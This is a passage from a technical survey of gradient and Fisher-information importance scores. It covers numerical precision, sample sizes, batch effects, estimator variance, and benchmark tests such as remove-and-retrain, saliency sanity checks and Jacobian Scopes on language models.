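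Rounding also matters when effects are small. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so an ablation that changes a logit of 10 by 0.01 can appear to do nothing. Gradients avoid subtracting two nearly equal outputs, but squaring them can also lose small values. In float16, another 16-bit format, a gradient of 0.0001 squares to zero. Even 32-bit arithmetic can affect a comparison. When Zhang and colleagues rescored their single-prompt correction with a 64-bit readout, its advantage over patching only the largest estimates in Gemma-2-9B fell from 17–26% to 10–23%.

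More data reduces sampling noise but not approximation error. When the first class is correct 70% of the time, the first-order score averages zero, although removing the feature raises the loss by 0.116. With 8,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about −0.01 to 0.01, far below the true increase of 0.116. The standard error is as small as the approximation error at 16 labels, and further labels mainly narrow the interval around the wrong value. Half the Fisher information is a better estimate of the KL divergence, so it takes about 73 labels for its standard error to become as small as its approximation error.

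Zhang and colleagues estimate a head's average effect by combining attribution patching over many prompts with exact patches on a few. Attribution patching over many prompts has little noise, but it has approximation error, which the exact patches are used to correct. The exact patches involve no approximation, but their average is noisy because a head's effect varies between prompts. Using that average directly gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as the combination, probably because the approximation error varies less between prompts than the effect does.

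### Sample sizes

The average of $n$ independent gate derivatives has a variance of $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single one. In the three-class example, $s^2 = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so to tell a mean of 0.01 from zero we need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.21}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}000.$$

Even then, the interval excludes zero only about half the time, because the sample mean is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 16,500 labels. The sign is hard to determine whenever positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Determining it for a single connection in a language model can take far more tokens than this.

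The noise in a mean square depends on the fourth moment, the average of $g^4$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2\Big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^4] - (\mathbb{E}[g^2])^2}{n}.$$

Dividing the variance by the squared score gives a relative variance of $(\kappa - 1)/n$, where $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[g^4]/(\mathbb{E}[g^2])^2$ measures how much rare, large values dominate. In the example, $\kappa$ is 1.76, so we need about 300 labels for a relative standard error of 5%. If $g$ followed a normal distribution, $\kappa$ would be 3 and we would need 800 labels.

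Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $q$ of inputs and behaves as before when active. Both moments are multiplied by $q$, so $\kappa$ becomes $\kappa/q$.

| Summary of $g$ | Goal | Samples if always active | Samples if active on 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Tell a mean of 0.01 on active inputs from zero | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Mean absolute value | 5% standard error | 76 | 47,000 |
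| Mean square | 5% standard error | 300 | 70,000 |

Confident predictions have a similar effect. If the model gives the first class a probability of 0.99, the Fisher information is 0.0099, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of sampled labels that belong to another class. In this case $\kappa$ is 98, and a 5% standard error requires about 39,000 sampled labels. A sample of 100 labels has a 37% chance of containing only the first class. When that happens, the estimated score is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small, and the estimated standard error is zero, so the error can't be detected from the sample.

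Unusual inputs can cause the same problem even when the labels don't contribute to it. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, considers a one-neuron classifier whose score is proportional to the average of $x^2$. If the input $x$ follows Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, then its kurtosis is $\kappa = 3(\nu-2)/(\nu-4)$, where a smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails. Estimating the score with a 5% standard error takes 3,200 inputs at $\nu = 5$ and 24,800 at $\nu = 4.1$, and the number grows without limit as $\nu$ approaches 4.

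### Tokens from the same document

These sample sizes assume independent examples, but tokens from one document share a topic and a style. If each document supplies $L$ tokens and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big[1 + (L-1)\rho\big].$$

With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor in brackets is about 101. Estimating the mean square then requires about 31,000 tokens, or 31 documents, instead of 300 tokens.

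Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how groups of related questions affect the standard error of language models' test scores. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

Correlation between tokens can affect estimates of the mean square of $g$ much more than estimates of its mean. If the model's probabilities are right given all the preceding text, $g$ averages zero at each token whatever came before, so its values at different tokens are uncorrelated. But the squares can still be strongly correlated. For example, a chemistry feature may be active throughout a chemistry article and nowhere else.

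### Squaring after averaging

Some implementations average the gradients over a batch before squaring them. The average $\bar g$ of $b$ independent values with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ has the same mean and a variance of $s^2/b$. Since a mean square is the squared mean plus the variance,

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g^2] = m^2 + \frac{s^2}{b}.$$

As the batch grows, the score moves from the mean square towards the squared mean. The table compares the running example, at two label frequencies, with a feature whose gate derivative is small but steady (mean 0.1, variance 0.01).

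| Batch size | First class correct 70% of the time | First class correct 40% of the time | Steady feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.330 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| 128 | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.010 |

In the first column, the steady feature's score is less than a tenth of the other feature's. The two scores are equal at a batch size of 20, and the steady feature's is much higher at 128. Batch size can therefore change the ranking of features as well as the scale of their scores.

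In *Batch size invariant Adam*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) derive the same formula for the running average of squared gradients in Adam. They split each batch into small groups of fixed size and square each group's gradient before averaging, so the result no longer depends on the number of groups. According to *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), the variance term dominates when the batch is much smaller than the gradient's noise scale, a ratio of noise to signal. For a single feature, this ratio is $s^2/m^2$, which is only 2.7 when the first class is correct 40% of the time.

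If the labels come from the model, the mean gradient $m$ is zero on every input, and multiplying the squared batch average by the batch size $b$ gives the Fisher information on average. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) estimates the Fisher diagonal of language models this way. With labels from the data, the same correction gives $s^2 + bm^2$, which grows with the batch size. Even when the corrected estimate is unbiased, it is noisy. The average over a large batch is roughly normal, so its square has a relative standard deviation of about $\sqrt 2$, whatever the batch size. A 5% standard error takes 800 batches, or about 100,000 examples with batches of 128, compared with 300 examples if we square each example's gradient separately.

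Libraries also differ in whether they sum or average. Summing over a batch of $b$ examples makes the squared gradient $b^2$ times as large as averaging does. Opacus, a PyTorch library that computes a separate gradient for each example, assumes by default that the loss is an average and multiplies the gradients by the batch size to compensate. A reply in the forum thread *Why is grad_sample rescaled by the batch size?* explains that someone who sums the loss without changing this setting gets gradients that are too large. Another thread, *Why grad aggregation methods are different in DataParallel and DistributedDataParallel?*, quotes PyTorch's documentation for two ways of using several processors. One sums gradients across processors and the other averages them. For a summed loss on eight processors, the squared gradients would differ by a factor of 64.

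Multiplying every importance estimate by the same factor preserves their ranking but changes the size of a penalty and which estimates pass a fixed threshold. Van de Ven found that on a digit-recognition benchmark, elastic weight consolidation needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger with squared gradients from batches of 128 than with the exact Fisher information. In Li and colleagues' experiments with the same method on 100 image classes, using Adam's running average gave an accuracy of 75.3% with rescaling and 61.5% without rescaling. The order of squaring and summing had a much smaller effect in these experiments. Accuracy was 75.4% when the summed gradient was squared at the end of training and 76.0% when each example's gradient was squared.

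The problem mainly affects weights, because all the examples in a batch share them. Each example has its own activations, so one backward pass gives a separate gate derivative for each example's neurons, heads or latents. We can square these derivatives before averaging them, without another backward pass, as long as we first undo any division of the loss by the batch size.

### Two estimators of the Fisher information

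Squared gradients are not the only way to estimate the Fisher information from sampled labels. The earlier derivation showed that the second derivative of the log-probability averages to minus the Fisher information, so we can also average that second derivative and reverse its sign. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, compare the noise in the two estimates. Let $z'_y$ and $z''_y$ be the first and second derivatives of the logit for output $y$ with respect to a gate or weight. For a fixed input and $n$ sampled labels, the variances are

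$$V_1 = \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var}_p\Big[\big(z'_y - \mathbb{E}_p[z']\big)^2\Big], \qquad V_2 = \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var}_p\big(z''_y\big).$$

The first variance is that of $g^2$, so $V_1$ depends on the fourth moment of $g$, as before. $V_2$ depends only on how sharply the logits curve. In the three-class example, the feature acts linearly on a logit, so $V_2$ is zero and a single label gives exactly 0.21. $V_2$ is also zero for every weight in a network's last layer, and for a sigmoid neuron in the layer before that if its input is exactly zero, where the sigmoid has no curvature.

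Whether the squared gradient is less noisy than the estimator based on second derivatives can depend on the layer. Soen and Sun trained a four-layer sigmoid network on handwritten digits and drew 5,000 labels for a test image. The squared gradient had the lower variance in the first three layers. In the last layer, its variance was higher than in any other layer, while the second-derivative estimator had zero variance. Soen and Sun recommend choosing the estimator separately for each layer. However, the second-derivative estimator takes more computation and can give negative estimates. They also rule it out for networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero.

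When the inputs vary as well, they split the variance into two parts. With $N$ inputs and $K$ labels drawn for each, the variance of the squared-gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_x\big[F(x)\big] + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(g^2)\big]\Big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information on input $x$. Drawing more labels per input reduces only the second part. Soen and Sun expect this part to disappear as the model becomes confident, leaving the variation between inputs to dominate. For softmax outputs the opposite can happen, because both parts shrink but the first shrinks faster. If a feature adds 1 to the logit of a class whose probability is always between 0.98 and 1, $F(x)$ stays between 0 and 0.02, and its variance cannot exceed 0.0001. The label variance at a probability of 0.99 is 0.0095, about a hundred times as large.

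### Bounds and random signs

Sun avoids sampling labels. One approach replaces the softmax matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ with simpler matrices that bound it. The upper bound drops $pp^\top$, and the lower bound keeps only the direction in logit space to which the output is most sensitive. In the three-class example, the true value is 0.21, the lower bound is 0.202, and the upper bound is 0.70. The lower bound is more useful here, and Sun proves that its error vanishes as the prediction becomes certain, while the upper bound stays loose.

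The other approach is a random estimate based on Hutchinson's method, a standard way to estimate sums of squares from random signs. For every input and class, we multiply the log-probability by $\sqrt{p_y}$, held constant during backpropagation, and by a random sign. We then add up all the terms, backpropagate the total once and square the resulting gradient:

$$\Big(\sum_{x,y} \xi_{xy}\sqrt{p(y\mid x)}\;g(x,y)\Big)^2, \qquad \xi_{xy} = \pm 1.$$

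The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent, so the estimate's average is the sum of $p\,g^2$, the Fisher information summed over the inputs. In the three-class example, the estimate is 0.617, 0.117, 0.080 or 0.025 with equal probability, so its average is 0.21.

The relative standard deviation of this estimate is at most $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. On the three-class example it is 1.13, which is worse than the 0.87 from sampling one label. But when the first class has probability 0.99, a single sampled label has a relative standard deviation of 9.8, so the random signs are far more reliable. They also cover a whole batch in one backward pass. Averaging over $J$ similar batches reduces the relative standard deviation to about $\sqrt{2/J}$, or 12.5% for 128 batches.

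Sun tested the estimators on six combinations of model and task, with 128 batches of 64 examples each. The average relative error of the random-sign estimate ranged from 11% to 22%, and that of the empirical Fisher from 17% to more than 5,000%. Four of the six models had an untrained output layer, so the two fine-tuned language models are more informative about fully trained networks. On those two, the random-sign estimate had errors of 16% and 18%, the lower bound 11% and 5%, and the empirical Fisher 5,390% and 115%.

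These figures may overstate the bias that data labels cause. Sun computed the empirical Fisher with one backward pass per batch, which suggests that Sun summed the gradients over the batch before squaring them. An average of relative errors also gives great weight to parameters whose true Fisher information is tiny. Sun did not test whether the estimators rank parameters differently.

### Exact sums over classes

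When there are few classes, summing over all of them is the simplest way to remove label noise. Suppose the model gives the first class a probability of 0.7 on half the inputs and 0.99 on the other half. Estimating the Fisher information with a 5% standard error then takes about 1,040 inputs with one sampled label each, or about 330 with exact sums. If each exact sum takes three backward passes, the total computation is almost the same, and the estimate no longer depends on rarely sampled labels.

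Van de Ven recommends using fewer inputs before giving up the exact sum. On a benchmark in which a network learns ten image classes two at a time, exact sums on 500 inputs gave 84.6% accuracy with 668 seconds of training, compared with 83.8% and 817 seconds for one sampled label on every input. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the time saving is clearer than the accuracy gain.

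Averaging exactly over the labels takes one backward pass per class, which is impractical for a language model, but features that act directly on the logits require only the variance formula. The empirical Fisher cannot be averaged this way, because that would require the true frequency of each label for a given input, and a dataset usually contains only one label per input.

### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

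We can report a confidence interval for any of these averages by treating $g$, $\lvert g\rvert$ or $g^2$ as the score of one example and using Miller's formula for grouped data. To compare two features, we do better to compute the interval for the difference between their scores on the same examples. If one feature adds 1 to the first logit and another adds 0.9, we would need about 130 labels per feature to tell their Fisher scores apart using separate samples, but on shared labels the first feature has the larger squared derivative every time.

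Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for ranks, which have no simple standard-error formula. To bootstrap by document, we draw documents at random with replacement until we have as many as in the original sample, keep all the tokens in each, and recompute the scores and ranks. After a few hundred repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of a feature's ranks shows how uncertain its rank is.

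Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, bootstrapped the scores of connections in language models, and some scores changed sign between resamples. They kept only the connections whose confidence interval lay beyond a threshold. However, to compute the intervals, they divided the standard deviation across ten resamples by $\sqrt{10}$. That standard deviation is already the standard error, so their intervals are about three times too narrow, and more resamples would narrow them further without any new data.

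Their filter improved the selected connections' score on the measure that rewards task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of the six it made the connections reproduce the full model's behaviour less closely. An uncertain sign is therefore a poor reason to treat a connection as unimportant.

### Split-half ranking checks

Checking a whole ranking is harder than checking one pair. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, prove that two independent scores with means $\mu_i > \mu_j$ come out in the right order with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

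$$\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 \le \varepsilon\,(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of the scores. To guarantee a whole top-$k$ set, they add up $\varepsilon$ over every pair of a selected and an unselected feature. Picking 10 features out of 100 involves 900 pairs, so 95% confidence would require each gap to be 134 times the combined standard error. If the errors were normal, a gap of about four times would be enough, so the guarantee is too cautious for most practical uses.

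A more direct check is to measure split-half reliability. We divide the documents at random into two halves, score every feature on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation between two samples of the full size as $2r/(1+r)$. For example, a correlation of 0.6 between the halves gives an estimate of 0.75 for full-size samples. We should also count how many of the top features the halves share, because a few very large scores can produce a high correlation even when the ranking of the other features is mostly noise.

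The check also helps explain a poor match with ablation. If noise is the only problem, a score with a full-sample reliability of 0.75 can have a correlation of up to $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, with the true effects. If the halves agree almost perfectly but the scores still predict ablations badly, collecting more data will not help.

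## Tests on input features

Pixels, tokens and table columns are convenient for testing gradient scores because we can remove them without altering the network. In one of the largest tests on images, the best scores by far were averages of squared gradients over noisy copies of the input. These averages are closely related to the empirical Fisher.

### Averaging over noisy copies

A heatmap of an image classifier's gradients usually looks speckled, with high values at pixels that have no obvious connection to the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the gradient fluctuates over changes too small to see. When they shifted an image slightly in a random direction, it looked the same and the network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. They therefore proposed adding random noise to the image many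 times and averaging the gradients. Two later variants average the squared gradients or take their variance. For a class score $S$, a pixel $x_i$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, let $d_i = \partial S(x+\epsilon)/\partial x_i$. The three scores are

$$\text{SmoothGrad} = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[d_i], \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[d_i^2], \qquad \text{VarGrad} = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(d_i - \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[d_i])^2\big].$$

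SmoothGrad-Squared is the second moment of the gradient about zero, and VarGrad is the second moment about its mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. The empirical Fisher is also a second moment about zero, but it averages over the examples in a dataset rather than over perturbations of one example. It uses the gradient of the label's log-probability, while SmoothGrad-Squared usually uses the gradient of a class score. For a gate, the empirical Fisher also multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.

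Suppose the feature in the three-class example is an input with value 1 that the network adds to the first logit, and the noise raises or lowers it by 0.5 with equal probability. The derivative of the first class's log-probability is then 0.206 when the noise raises the input and 0.414 when it lowers it. SmoothGrad is 0.310, SmoothGrad-Squared is 0.107 and VarGrad is 0.011. Without noise, the squared gradient is 0.09, which is the empirical Fisher when the label is always the first class. If we differentiate the first logit instead, every gradient is 1 and VarGrad is zero, although removing the feature still changes the prediction.

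VarGrad is zero in that case because it measures curvature. For small noise, it is approximately $\sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $S$. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) concludes that VarGrad is unrelated to the ordinary gradient map, whereas SmoothGrad is roughly that map plus terms from higher derivatives.

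Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They chose these settings by eye, since they had no correct heatmap to compare against. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that the noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range. For example, a black pixel falls below the minimum value in half the samples, so the average includes heatmaps for images that could not exist.

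### The remove-and-retrain test

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested these scores by deleting pixels. Deletion can lower a network's accuracy both by removing information and by producing images unlike any the network saw in training. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a trained network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

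Their test, remove-and-retrain, therefore trains a new network after each deletion. They scored every pixel of every training and test image, replaced the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the altered images. If the scoring method is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They compared 18 scoring methods on three datasets, with a random ranking and a simple edge filter as controls. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food-101). Accuracy on unaltered images was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101.

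| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random, and removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients reduced it even less. SmoothGrad needed 15 times as many gradients as the plain gradient method and gave the worst ranking in the table. The two second-moment scores, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, ranked pixels far better than random. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where accuracy after removal was 66.8% for gradients, 68.2% for integrated gradients,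 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad.

The first three probably did worse than random because of the signs of their scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so the 10% they kept had the most negative gradients. These pixels can matter as much as those with the most positive gradients. For example, Smilkov and colleagues point out that the gradient for a ball may be positive if the ball is white on a dark background and negative if it is dark on a bright one. The last two columns of the table support this explanation. Keeping the 10% of pixels with the highest gradients gave 78.8% accuracy and keeping the 10% with the lowest gave 78.4%, both about ten points better than keeping random pixels.

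Squaring a single gradient, which gives the same ranking as taking its absolute value, made all the basic methods slightly better than random. The much larger improvement required both squaring and averaging over noise. Hooker and colleagues did not explain this improvement, but they observed that the mean gradient was often much smaller than the mean square. When it is, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are nearly equal, so both mostly measure how much the gradient fluctuates around the image.

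Because the sign matters so much, it helps to check which formula a paper means by "SmoothGrad". The original definition averages the gradients without taking absolute values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it with absolute values inside the average, which prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. According to Hooker and colleagues, the public code for SmoothGrad squares the gradients by default.

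### Objections to retraining

The main objection is that the retrained network is not the one we want to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the test mainly indicates whether a method finds the dataset's key features. If a network relies on a bird's beak and we remove every beak, a new network can learn to use the feathers instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, even though the score correctly rated the beak as important to the original network.

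Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can hide an important feature. But they argue that if accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used the removed pixels, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal when the last redundant copy disappears. They also showed that a bad ranking can look good without retraining. They made an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information and ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Performance still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until the 12 uninformative inputs had been removed.

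Given this reply, a large fall in accuracy is good evidence for a score, but a small fall is ambiguous. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found no loss of accuracy for integrated gradients until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The original network may still have used many of those pixels.

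The pattern of removed pixels can also leak information. Each image has its own pattern, which depends on the object's shape and on the gradients of a network that has already learned the classes. A new network could learn to recognise a bird from the outline of the grey area that replaced it. Hooker and colleagues did not test for this. Leakage can only help the retrained network, so it cannot explain the fall to 8.3% with SmoothGrad-Squared. It could explain some of the high accuracy with plain gradients. Since it would affect the most positive and most negative pixels alike, it is an alternative to the explanation based on signs.

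The test also favours scores that are concentrated in one area. A network can infer much of what is missing from neighbouring pixels if we delete scattered pixels, but not if we delete the whole object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* tested the effect by blurring its own method's output, after which the method did about as well as the best ones in the comparison. Results from keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them also suggest this effect. A network trained on the top 10% of pixels by SmoothGrad-Squared was 73.1% accurate, compared with 83.3% for SmoothGrad, so the two tests rank these methods in opposite orders. Hooker and colleagues consider the second test less informative because most methods score similarly on it. But it is a version of sufficiency, which can conflict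 with comprehensiveness.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer at a time from the output to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

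Plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially in these checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were randomized. The heatmap resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, but it stayed high if they ignored the signs, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the image is visible in the heatmap even when the gradients are meaningless. The gate version of the empirical Fisher would have the same problem with pixels, because it multiplies each squared gradient by a squared pixel value, which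 removes the signs that revealed the change.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the checks to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the weight check on a new type of image classifier. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a heatmap of that object. The researchers made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its heatmap looked clearly different on a random network, so it passed the check, as did plain gradients.

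Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing was always weak evidence for a method, because any score that depends on the weights will change when the weights do, even if it doesn't predict the effect of removing a pixel.

### Fisher scores for images and sound

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, connect the squared scores to Fisher information more directly. For an output probability $p_y$, they score feature $i$ by

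$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[\frac{(\partial_i p_y)^2}{p_y}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[p_y\,(\partial_i \ln p_y)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is class $y$'s share of the Fisher information, averaged over noisy copies. In the three-class example without noise, the first class contributes 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063 of the total 0.21. On CIFAR-10, the score's rank correlation with SmoothGrad-Squared was 0.95, so dividing by the probability changed the pixel ranking only slightly.

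Their full method also accounts for correlations between features, which changes the ranking a great deal. They tested it without retraining, by masking features from the least important upwards and measuring how often the prediction stayed the same. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. Squaring raised SmoothGrad's score from 53.8 to 58.4 on images and from 73.9 to 76.3 on film reviews, but lowered it from 47.2 to 39.4 on speech. The full method scored 65.1 on images, 79.4 on film reviews and 76.3 on speech. The gains from squaring were much smaller than in the remove-and-retrain test.

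*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) scores image regions by how much they affect the whole predicted distribution. The method uses the gradient of each class's log-probability to find the directions in pixel space along which the prediction changes fastest. It then projects the image onto the leading directions and ranks pixels by the size of the result. With $C$ classes there are at most $C-1$ such directions, so the method needs only $C$ gradients and doesn't have to build the full Fisher matrix.

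They replaced 1% to 3% of the pixels with noise in brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal scans. In every task, the gap between the damage from high-ranked and low-ranked pixels was wider for their method than for six others, including DeepSHAP and several forms of class activation mapping, which builds heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps. But they did not compare it with a plain gradient, and in two of the three tasks the two would give the same ranking. With two classes, the only direction is the gradient of the difference between the logits, $\nabla s$, and the projected image is

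$$\frac{\nabla s \cdot x}{\lVert\nabla s\rVert^2}\,\nabla s.$$

The fraction is the same for every pixel, so the method ranks pixels by $\lvert\partial s/\partial x_i\rvert$. The comparison also used different rules for choosing low-ranked pixels. For the other methods, these came from the bottom of the same heatmap, but for the Fisher method they were the smallest values left in the image after the projection, which are probably mostly its darkest pixels.

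Sengupta and Anastasio also altered the images adversarially, changing each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. The Fisher heatmaps changed more than the others, and for X-rays and retinal scans the correlation between the original and new heatmaps was near zero. Sengupta and Anastasio treat this as evidence of sensitivity to the model's local behaviour but caution that it does not establish faithfulness. Random heatmaps would also have a correlation near zero.

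### Tokens and Jacobian Scopes

For language models, the most direct comparison between a Fisher score and ordinary gradients comes from Liu and colleagues. Their three Jacobian Scopes all have the form

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t\rVert,$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the model's last hidden state with respect to token $t$'s embedding, and $v$ selects the aspect of the prediction to explain. Each takes one backward pass.

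- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen word, so the score is the size of that logit's gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction to which the whole predicted distribution is most sensitive.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself. Lengthening the hidden state multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident. Doubling the logits in the three-class example would raise the first class's probability from 0.70 to 0.91.

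Liu and colleagues illustrated each variant with a task suited to it. They used Semantic Scope to trace the word "liberal" to "Columbia" earlier in the sentence. They used Fisher Scope to match phrases in a translation of Dante, where several wordings are plausible, and Temperature Scope to find the past values that influenced a numerical forecast.

They then compared all three with older methods on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word depends on distant context, and the other dataset contains German sentences with English translations. In each passage, they replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. The table shows the average fall for some of the models, and higher is better. The last column shows results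 for the translation test with padding tokens in place of zeros.

| Score | Llama-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation | Same, with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
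| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

Liu and colleagues report that the best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They picked the best methods using the same passages as in the comparison, so a comparison between fixed methods is more informative. With zeros as the replacement, Fisher Scope outperformed Semantic Scope by 0.01 to 0.14 and input times gradient by 0.02 to 0.11 across all 12 combinations. These differences are small, but they are notable because Fisher Scope does not use the correct token, whose probability the test measures. Using 256 directions instead of one improved Fisher Scope only slightly and took 256 backward passes.

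Among the older methods, integrated gradients had the clearest win. It led on translation with Gemma-3 4B when zeros replaced the tokens, but fell behind Fisher and Temperature Scope when padding replaced them.

Fisher Scope uses the model's own predictions, so its results do not apply to the empirical Fisher. For a single passage, the empirical Fisher would rank tokens by the gradient of the correct token's log-probability. The closest score in the comparison is Semantic Scope, which uses the correct token's logit instead of its log-probability and did slightly worse than Fisher Scope throughout.

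### Table columns

Researchers can test importance scores by generating tabular data from a known formula and checking whether the scores recover it. In *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, Fluri created tables with 20 to 35 columns, trained a small network on each and compared the importance scores from five methods with the true coefficients. The methods included integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network. DeepLIFT matched the coefficients best in five of six settings. Adding columns with no effect on the outcome did little harm, but strong correlations between columns made every method less accurate.

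Correlated features can make a score disagree with the true coefficients even if the score describes the network perfectly. If two columns are nearly identical, a network can rely on either one, regardless of which the formula uses. Fluri's networks had also learned the formula only partly. They explained 42% to 61% of the variance in new data, compared with about 86% for a model given the correct form of the equation. A mismatch may therefore come from an error in the network rather than in the score. Fluri did not test plain gradients or any Fisher score, so the study offers no direct evidence about the empirical Fisher on tabular data.

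## Tests on features and connections inside language models

Researchers can test attention heads, sparse autoencoder latents and the connections between them by switching them off, even though these parts have no obvious meaning to a person. They have measured the change in the whole output distribution, in the probability of one answer and in the loss, as well as how well a model performs when only its top-scoring parts remain. The same importance score can predict one of these results almost perfectly and another poorly.

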